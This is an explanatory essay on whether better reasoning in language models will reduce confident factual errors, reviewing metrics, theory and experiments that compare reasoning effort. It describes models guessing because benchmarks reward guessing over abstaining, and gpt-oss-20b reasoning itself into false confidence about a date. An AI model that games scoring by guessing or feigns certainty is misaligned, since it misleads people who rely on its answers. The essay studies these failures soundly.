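# Will better reasoning in language models reduce confident factual errors within a few years?

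## What counts as a confident error, and what reasoning models do

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text and answer questions by producing text a fragment at a time. Many of their factual answers are right, but some are false and written in the same assured tone, so a reader who does not already know the answer gets no warning. Most researchers call these false answers hallucinations. Since September 2024, developers have also trained their leading models to work through a problem in writing, often at length, before answering. These reasoning models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but practitioners disagree about whether better reasoning will also make false answers rare.

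People who disagree about this often conflate whether confident errors will fall over the next few years with whether better reasoning will be the cause. Errors could fall because developers reward models for answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, connect them to search engines, or build larger models that store more facts, and reasoning might contribute little to any of these. Reasoning could also reduce errors while another change in training increases them. So someone who expects a steep fall and someone who doubts that reasoning does much for factual accuracy could both be right.

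### Confident errors and their neighbours

A confident error is a false factual statement made without any signal of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. If the model had written "I am not sure, but possibly 3 July", the date would still have been wrong, but the reader would have known to check it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls a hedged error like this "a hypothesis offered for consideration" and does not count it as a hallucination.

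"Confident" describes the wording of an answer, regardless of the model's internal state. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They found plausibility too weak a criterion because current models sound fluent about nearly everything. By their definition, a model that hedged every sentence would make no confident errors, but it would be of little use because, as Yona and colleagues point out, a hedge that appears everywhere carries no information about any particular answer.

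Mistakes in reasoning are a different kind of failure from missing knowledge. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the question contained all the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday that way, so success at counting letters is weak evidence that reasoning will prevent errors about birthdays.

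Another kind of error is misreporting a supplied document, as when a model summarises a contract and changes a notice period from thirty days to sixty. Researchers who study text generation first used "hallucination" for this kind of error, and many still count it as one. They call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied material and extrinsic if it contradicts the outside world. The birthday error is extrinsic, and the dispute over reasoning is mainly about errors like it.

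Research on hallucination often doesn't clearly separate confident errors from errors in which the model expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include answers in which the model said it was unsure.

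Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors by what happens when someone rewords the question without adding a hint. If some rewording brings out the right answer, the model had access to the fact but misapplied it. They call this a semantic illusion, after the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know the ark was Noah's. If no rewording works, they call the error a confabulation and conclude that the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. The label depends partly on how many rewordings the tester tries.

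### From pretraining to reasoning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the network predicts the next word, and the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections when the prediction is off. This produces a base model with a broad stock of information. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the training text has no labels marking sentences as true or false and provides only examples of fluent language.

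Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it further on selected examples, such as good answers to typical questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from human preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks whether the answer is right. Rewards from these programs made reasoning models possible.

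OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. On that year's AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, and the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI described the training only in outline.

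Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in detail. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model and told it to write out its reasoning first and its answer afterwards. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. A program then checked the final answers, comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against test cases. Each attempt received a score, called its advantage, relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

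$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) The mean reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the text of the right attempts, including the reasoning, more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

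Nobody graded the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 training steps, the experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, and its responses grew steadily longer. It began to check its own work and try other approaches. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

The problems in this recipe came from mathematics, programming and logic, so the reward did not directly measure whether the model got dates or biographies right. A wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earned nothing for accuracy, which is one reason theorists give for why models guess. The company added further rounds of training on general questions for the finished DeepSeek-R1, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Other developers may use different methods, and outsiders know little about how companies train their most advanced models today.

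Training affects how well a model reasons. A separate setting, reasoning effort, influences how much intermediate text the model produces before it answers. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's current guide for programmers lists seven levels of effort, from "none" to "max", although not every model offers all of them. Depending on the problem, a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The level does not fix this number, since models use fewer tokens on easy tasks at any setting.

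Users can no longer turn reasoning off in some of the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning, and thinking cannot be turned off on Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Outsiders can still compare such a model at low and high effort, but they can no longer run the simpler experiment of asking it the same questions with and without reasoning.

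### Measuring errors: o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini

In September 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of two of its own models that can be used to define most of the current measures. The test was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer, chosen to be hard for GPT-4 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). It has 4,326 questions, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark paper. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The models had no access to the web.

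| Measure | How to compute it | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention | unanswered ÷ all questions | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy when answering | right answers ÷ answers given | 24% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
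| Net score | percentage right − percentage wrong | −51 | −4 |

OpenAI reported the top three rows, and the rest are calculated from them. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, the measure most leaderboards use. But its successor gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, and only two fewer right ones.

The hallucination rate and the net score come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed at the testing company Artificial Analysis. Their hallucination rate asks what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer. For o4-mini there were 76 such questions in every hundred, and it gave a wrong answer to 75 of them. For gpt-5-thinking-mini there were 78, and it gave a wrong answer to 26. (Their formula also counts partly correct answers among the failures, a category that SimpleQA does not have.)

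A wrong answer lowers the net score as much as a right answer raises it, so a guess improves the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that never answers scores zero, an oddity that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested, and it is higher than the scores of both models in the table.

Other publications use "hallucination rate" for different quantities. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the newer model, the term means the plain error rate on SimpleQA (75% and 26%) in one place and the share of individual factual claims that contain an error in another.

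The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. In the system card's results, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, answered 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 52% incorrectly, while the reasoning model o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% incorrectly. o3 has the lower error rate, but it does worse by the AA-Omniscience formula, at about 100% against 93%, because GPT-4o abstained on about 4% of the questions and o3 on almost none.

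Both models in the table are reasoning models with almost equal accuracy, so neither the presence of reasoning nor a difference in accuracy explains the large gap in errors. The gap comes mostly from how often each model abstains. OpenAI states that it trained the GPT-5 models partly to reduce factual hallucinations, which likely explains the difference. Better reasoning may also have contributed, since a model might use its intermediate text to detect that it lacks an answer, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less "especially when reasoning". Too much changed between the two models for their scores to separate these causes.

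The newer model left 52% of the questions unanswered and answered 22% correctly. If o4-mini's answers were removed at random until 52% of the questions were unanswered, it would have correct answers to about 12% of all questions. So if the two models knew roughly the same facts, the newer one mostly abstained where it would have been wrong.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The table cannot show calibration because it records answers but not confidence.

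Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. If o4-mini had attached "24% sure" to every answer it gave on SimpleQA, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers would have carried the same label. Telling them apart requires what Yona and colleagues call discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones.

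### How large a fall, and by when

"A few years" means by about 2029. People who predict that errors will fall "substantially" may mean a halving or a tenfold cut, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other. Halving gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26% error rate on SimpleQA would bring it to 13%, and a tenfold cut would bring it to 2.6%.

Moving from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini already cut the error rate by more than half, but the newer model left half the questions unanswered. An exact forecasting question would have to fix both the test and the permitted rate of abstention, since a model can bring its error rate to zero by declining to answer anything. With accuracy held at 22%, the tenfold cut would be hard to achieve, because the model would have to be right in about nine of every ten answers it gave, and gpt-5-thinking-mini was right in fewer than five.

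## Theories of why models state falsehoods, and what reasoning could change

The question about Adam Kalai's birthday opened a September 2025 preprint. A revised version appeared in *Nature* the following spring as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets out a general theory that traces confident errors to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining makes a model prone to inventing facts, and the tests developers later use to compare models reward it for guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

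### Why pretraining produces errors

Language models state some falsehoods because they repeat errors in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to error-free text will still write false statements.

The proof connects writing true statements with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can serve as a sorter. If it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors), label the statement valid; otherwise label it invalid. The theorem is then:

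$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. The last two terms are often small. A birthday question, for instance, has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". When both terms are small, a model that sorts 10% of the test statements wrongly will produce output that is at least about 20% false.

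The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model must have given it a probability above the threshold of $1/|E|$. That is more than twice the statement's weight in the test, because random errors fill only half of the test. The sorter can also reject true statements because the model gave them too little probability. A calibrated model puts as much total probability on statements below the threshold as the training text does. The few valid statements there can account for only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

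Calibration here means that statements above the threshold appear about as often in the model's output as in the training text, which is narrower than the match between confidence and accuracy. Pretraining pushes $\delta$, the difference between these two frequencies, towards zero, because whenever they differ, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

How many errors this forces depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can sort correct from incorrect spelling almost perfectly. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

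Even if a model memorises every fact it sees once, the share of such facts indicates how much it has never seen. This follows from Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items occurring once in a random sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people mentioned only once, about one in five further statements from the same source will concern somebody new. The text the model imitates gives dates, so the model gives one too, and for a person it has never seen, the date will be wrong 364 times in 365. The bound is nearly tight, since the paper describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is about equal to the share of facts seen once.

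With all its terms, the bound is:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the share of facts seen once, $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and $N$ is the number of training examples. For birthdays with $\text{sr}$ at 20% and perfect calibration, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19%. A million examples give less than 8%, so the simple version holds only for very large collections.

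The theorem also assumes that facts are random and independent, that each can be written in only one way, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. People don't ask chatbots questions in those proportions, so the 20% isn't a forecast for ChatGPT. Kalai and colleagues expect more realistic conditions, such as errors in the training text, to raise error rates. They report that follow-up experiments by other researchers largely support the relationship.

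Kalai and colleagues suggest that some errors may be the fault of the model itself. Capital cities appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, on publishers' pages and in CVs, yet models have often invented references to them, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and colleagues similarly attribute miscounts of the letters in DEEPSEEK to the way the model receives the word, in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which make the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1 avoided this problem by spelling the word out.

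### Why guessing survives later training

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and to some extent it does. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing a birthday at random gives a model a 1-in-365 chance of a point it would not get by abstaining. However unsure the model is, guessing never lowers its score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

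Their remedy is to state a confidence target in the question and enforce it with a penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the target. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is:

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The average score from answering is positive only when $p$, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the target $t$. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2, so it should abstain. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, which AA-Omniscience uses in its net score, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

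Negative marking is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, and that developers should put such penalties into the main benchmarks instead of leaving them to specialised hallucination tests. When the penalty is unstated, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses can each be right for some purpose. Stating it lets the same model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

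The paper illustrates this by repeating the SimpleQA comparison between o4-mini and its successor, which it calls GPT-5-mini. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When the researchers told it that guessing carried no penalty, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% incorrectly. Under the same instruction, o4-mini scored 20.2% and 79.3%, so the two models had about the same knowledge. Only about 9% of the extra answers GPT-5-mini gave under the new instruction were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction.

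Getting models to abstain well when asked is harder. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same questions with targets of 75% and 90%. All four scored below zero at both targets, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The blog post *Paper close reading* points out gaps in the incentive theory. The theory concerns uncertainty, so it leaves out mistakes in logic that a model makes without any sign of doubt. It also leaves out the human or automated graders used in training, which may reward plausible falsehoods they fail to detect. The post also raises the question of why leading models hallucinate less even as their benchmark scores climb, if training for benchmarks causes hallucination. One likely answer is that developers also train against hallucination for their customers' sake, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-5. If so, right-or-wrong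 grading slows progress but doesn't prevent it.

### The impossibility theorems and the replies

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a more sweeping conclusion, that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training or prompts. It defines hallucination broadly, as any answer other than the single correct one that a computable function gives for each possible question.

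The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It starts with a numbered list of models that a computer could generate, long enough to include every existing model, and a numbered list of all possible questions. Xu and colleagues then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all models up to that number (the first 100 models for question 100, for example), every model is wrong infinitely often. A model that reasons at length is still a program of this kind, so Xu and colleagues infer that step-by-step reasoning cannot eliminate hallucination.

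This proof defines the correct answer as one that the models did not give. Real facts, such as a person's date of birth, don't depend on what models output, so the theorem gives no estimate of how often models will fail on questions people actually ask. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for errors on problems within a model's computing ability, which would include nearly any question about a date or a name. They also exempt models that can consult outside sources, because the proof assumes that models learn only from training examples.

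Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that a model can get infinitely many questions wrong and still rarely make an error in use. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model is wrong on every question after the twentieth, users see an error only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training data, a suitable algorithm can make the probability of error as small as desired, even though Xu's theorem holds.

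Suzuki and colleagues' algorithm memorises every question and answer in the training data, and returns a blank for any other question. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are more than $10^{42}$ possible strings of 30 characters, and the proof requires more examples than that. The researchers don't propose building the algorithm. The result removes a supposed barrier in principle, but it isn't evidence that errors will become rare by 2029.

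The proof counts the memoriser's blanks as errors, though most people would call them abstentions. If they are abstentions, the memoriser never makes a confident error. OpenAI's preprint makes the same point with a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". Xu and colleagues accept that a model cannot hallucinate if it never answers, and they apply their conclusion only to models that eventually answer a question outside their training data.

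Models can avoid confident errors by leaving some questions unanswered. Better reasoning will not remove the need for this entirely, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. But a model may not need to be very capable to know when to decline. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out how confident to be in its answer.

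### How reasoning could reduce errors

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *Paper close reading* gives the example of a chatbot that tries to solve $x^2 + 2x - 1 = 0$ and gets $1 \pm \sqrt{2}$ because it drops a minus sign in the last step. Substituting $1 + \sqrt{2}$ into the left side gives about 9.7 instead of zero, so a model that checks its work will catch the error. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had this kind of self-correction in mind when he predicted that reasoning models would hallucinate less.

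The theorem about sorting statements shows that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. This sets only a minimum for errors and doesn't guarantee that a model can recognise its own mistakes. For some facts, recognition is no easier than recall. For example, a model that has never seen Kalai's birthday has nothing to check the answer "3 July" against.

A model can also answer a question more than once and compare the results. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai disagreed, so anyone who saw them all would have known not to trust them. Kalai and colleagues tested this idea on SimpleQA by having each model answer every question twice, independently, and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model kept its first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

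| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, after comparison | Wrong, after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The paper reports accuracy and net score, and subtracting one from the other shows how many answers were wrong. The comparison removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Every model also lost some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

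This is good evidence that models often hold enough information to detect a bad answer. It is weaker evidence that reasoning itself would help, because the two answers were independent. A model that reconsiders within one chain of reasoning can see its first answer and may simply repeat it. Kalai and colleagues also describe all four as reasoning models, so the models probably made at least some of the errors in the second column despite reasoning first.

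Comparing a model's answers across several attempts works better for some kinds of error than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, distinguish slips in reasoning, which vary between attempts, from gaps in knowledge, which they expect to produce the same wrong answer every time. On their account, a majority vote helps with slips but not with gaps. The three birthdays don't fit this distinction neatly, since the model lacked the fact but its answers still varied. No vote could have produced the right date, but the disagreement was a sound reason to abstain. Comparison fails completely only when a model repeats the same falsehood, such as a common misconception absorbed in training.

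Finally, a model that reasons before it answers can first write "I don't have a reliable source for this" and then answer accordingly. Without reasoning, a model asked for a birthday must commit to a date almost immediately. Whether reasoning leads a model to express doubt depends on its training and on the question. *Paper close reading* tested a later DeepSeek model on the birthday question, and the model invented dates with or without reasoning. When the prompt added that it could say it didn't know, it did so in both conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they didn't know without being offered the option. These few trials used only one question, but they suggest that permission to abstain mattered more than reasoning did.

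### What reasoning cannot supply

A model without a search engine can reason only from its training and the user's question. It can combine facts from these, so it might work out a birth year from somebody's age at a known event. But it can't derive a fact from unrelated ones, so if neither source contains any information about a person's birthday, reasoning won't supply it. When asked for an isolated fact it never learned, the best a model can do is say that it doesn't know.

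Search can supply facts a model lacks, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. According to the preprint, right-or-wrong grading still favours answering over abstaining when a search finds nothing useful.

Language models have learned many facts that they fail to produce when asked directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes these facts from ones the model never learned, and finds that reasoning mostly helps with the facts it has learned. Reasoning might help by giving the model more computation before it answers, or by bringing up related facts that lead to the right one, much as recalling a colleague's office can help a person remember the colleague's name.

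The same process can also introduce errors, because a model recalling related facts may invent some of them and then draw a conclusion that follows logically from its inventions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that made-up facts in the reasoning make a false final answer more likely. With reasoning switched on, the DeepSeek model in the birthday trials wrote eight paragraphs before giving a wrong date, and its inventions were if anything more elaborate. A reader who sees this reasoning may trust the date more than a bare guess, although it has no more support.

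### Whether errors compound

More reasoning means more text, and more text offers more chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, has put this worry into a formula. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

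If $e$ is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a $0.999^{1000}$ chance of being correct, or about 37%. At 10,000 tokens, which reasoning models can reach on hard problems, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded in a seminar presentation that autoregressive LLMs "cannot be made factual" (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). His objections are much broader than this formula, and Brown University (2026) reported in April that he regards the whole approach as essentially a dead end.

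The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token has the same probability of error, that errors are independent of each other, and that a model can never recover from one (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a conversation excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*.

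The ability to recover from errors matters most for reasoning models. A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objected that a model writing out its thoughts can reach a wrong answer, then notice and correct it. Miranda suggests modelling this as a process that moves between two states, on track and off track. Suppose that at each token, a model on track has a 0.1% chance of going wrong and a model off track has a 1% chance of recovering. Over a long chain, the model will be on track 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, of the time, however long the chain grows. Without any recovery, that share would fall towards zero. These numbers are only illustrative, but even a modest ability to recover changes the prediction.

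DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results also fit the formula badly. Its accuracy on the AIME rose during training even as its answers grew much longer. The formula could still hold if training lowered $e$ at the same time, but $e$ would have to be tiny. To match R1-Zero's final accuracy of 78% with answers of 10,000 tokens, a model could make only one fatal error in every 40,000 tokens.

Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the assumption that all tokens carry the same risk of error. They cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that errors at these key tokens determine whether an answer is right. Concentrating errors in fewer tokens doesn't by itself make a flawless answer much more likely. If a 1,000-token answer averages one error, the chance that it has none is about 37%, whether errors can occur at any token or only at 90 key ones. The argument works only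 if the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they say that nobody has yet measured the necessary quantities together on one benchmark.

If errors aren't independent, later ones can also become more likely. In a simple model in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), each earlier error left in the text raises the risk of another, so the failure rate grows by a constant factor at every step. If it starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% per step, it reaches about 2% after 300 steps. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adds that the effect of an error depends on how strongly later text relies on earlier text. In a biography, a wrong birth year will make the subject's age wrong at every later event but may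 not affect the list of books.

LeCun's formula therefore predicts the reliability of long reasoning poorly, although uncorrected mistakes do spread. It also does little to explain errors on the birthday question, because a date is only a few tokens long and a model that doesn't know it is likely to get the first or second token wrong.

### Three sources of error

The arguments often concern different errors, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model may never have learned a fact, may have learned it but fail to recall it, or may have the facts it needs but draw the wrong conclusion from them.

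| Argument | Fact never learned | Fact learned but not recalled | Faulty inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining forces errors on one-off facts | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing | Applies | Applies | Applies if the model is unsure |
| No model can be right about everything (Xu and colleagues) | Little practical bearing | Little practical bearing | Applies to problems beyond the model's computing ability |
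| Checking is easier than producing | No help | Helps if related facts are available | Helps most |
| Comparing several answers | Can prompt abstention | Can prompt abstention or find the answer | Can find the answer |
| Registering doubt before answering | Can prompt abstention | Can prompt abstention or a further attempt | Helps unless the slip goes unnoticed |
| Reasoning adds no missing facts | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
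| Errors compound over a long chain | Little bearing | Applies if the model invents related facts | Applies unless the model corrects itself |

Better reasoning should reduce faulty inferences most directly, and it may help a model recall some facts that it has stored but can't readily produce. For facts the model never learned, better reasoning can reduce confident errors only by making the model decline to answer more often, which developers can also train for directly. How much the total number of confident errors falls depends on the mix of these errors. On a test full of obscure names and dates, a tenfold reduction would require declining far more often, better recall or access to outside sources, however good the model became at mathematics.

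Falsehoods that a model learned from its training text don't fit any of the three columns. The model recalls what it learned and may reason from it without error, and it will give consistent answers each time it is asked. Reasoning can expose such an error only if the model also has information that contradicts it.

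## Experiments that let the same model think longer

Researchers can test how thinking affects factual answers by asking one model the same questions at several levels of reasoning effort. The model has the same stored facts and the same training in when to say "I don't know" at every level, so any consistent difference in its answers comes from the text it writes before answering. The comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini could not isolate the effect of thinking.

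### Right answers barely increase

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) ran this experiment on 12 reasoning models without web access in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. Test-time scaling means spending more computation on each answer. The researchers used 800 questions from SimpleQA, which ask for isolated facts, and 824 from FRAMES, which often require combining several facts. One FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

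The researchers lengthened the thinking in whatever way each model allowed. Five models had an effort setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a budget of thinking tokens. For the five open models from DeepSeek and Qwen, the researchers inserted the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, to make it continue. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They didn't give this instruction to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, because both models declined more than 80% of the questions when they had it.

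Accuracy hardly changed for most models. o4-mini wrote ten times as much reasoning at high effort as at low and got about the same number of questions right. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly tripled its reasoning and gained less than two percentage points. On FRAMES, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b (a small open model from OpenAI) gained five points from low to medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although their reasoning tripled in length again.

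Only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved consistently. Its accuracy on FRAMES rose by 18 points as its average reasoning grew from 200 to 610 tokens. But the smallest budget, 256 tokens, often cut the model off mid-reasoning, and it then answered that it didn't know. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence that interrupting a model's reasoning lowers accuracy than that longer thinking raises it.

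A revised version of the study, with experiments up to March 2026, adds GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a third set of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved with a larger budget, again because small budgets had cut its reasoning short. GPT-5 didn't improve on SimpleQA. Its F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions it answered, stayed at about 52% while its reasoning became ten times longer.

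### Errors change because models answer more or fewer questions

Error rates changed much more than accuracy did, rising for some models and falling for others. Between low and high effort on SimpleQA, the error rate rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, but fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini. It fell by more than 12 points for one of the DeepSeek models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, when the researchers made it keep thinking.

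Zhao and colleagues then looked at the individual questions behind these changes. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini got wrong at low effort but not at high effort, it declined to answer 93.1% at high effort. If thinking had improved its recall, it should have answered many of these correctly. gpt-oss-20b showed the opposite pattern. Of the questions it got wrong only at high effort, it had declined to answer 95% at low effort.

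Longer thinking thus changed how often these models answered far more than it changed what they could recall. That can still help a reader, as it did with Grok-3 mini. Its accuracy stayed roughly level while its errors fell, so it must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. Longer thinking made gpt-oss-20b worse for the reader, because nearly all of its extra answers were false.

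The reasoning gpt-oss-20b wrote suggests how this happens. One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of an AI society. At low effort, the model considered a few possible years and then declined to answer. At high effort, it started out just as unsure, settled on "maybe in 2005", then claimed to remember a list of that year's fellows with Mylopoulos on it, and ended up "fairly sure" of a wrong date. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but they found it by reading selected examples, so they can't say how many of the new errors it explains.

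Separate attempts at a question cannot reinforce each other's made-up details in this way. When the researchers had each of five models answer every question up to 15 times and took a majority vote, errors fell for every model, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the improvement again came from models abstaining. Of the SimpleQA errors that voting removed for GPT-5 mini, 74% became "I don't know" and 26% became right answers.

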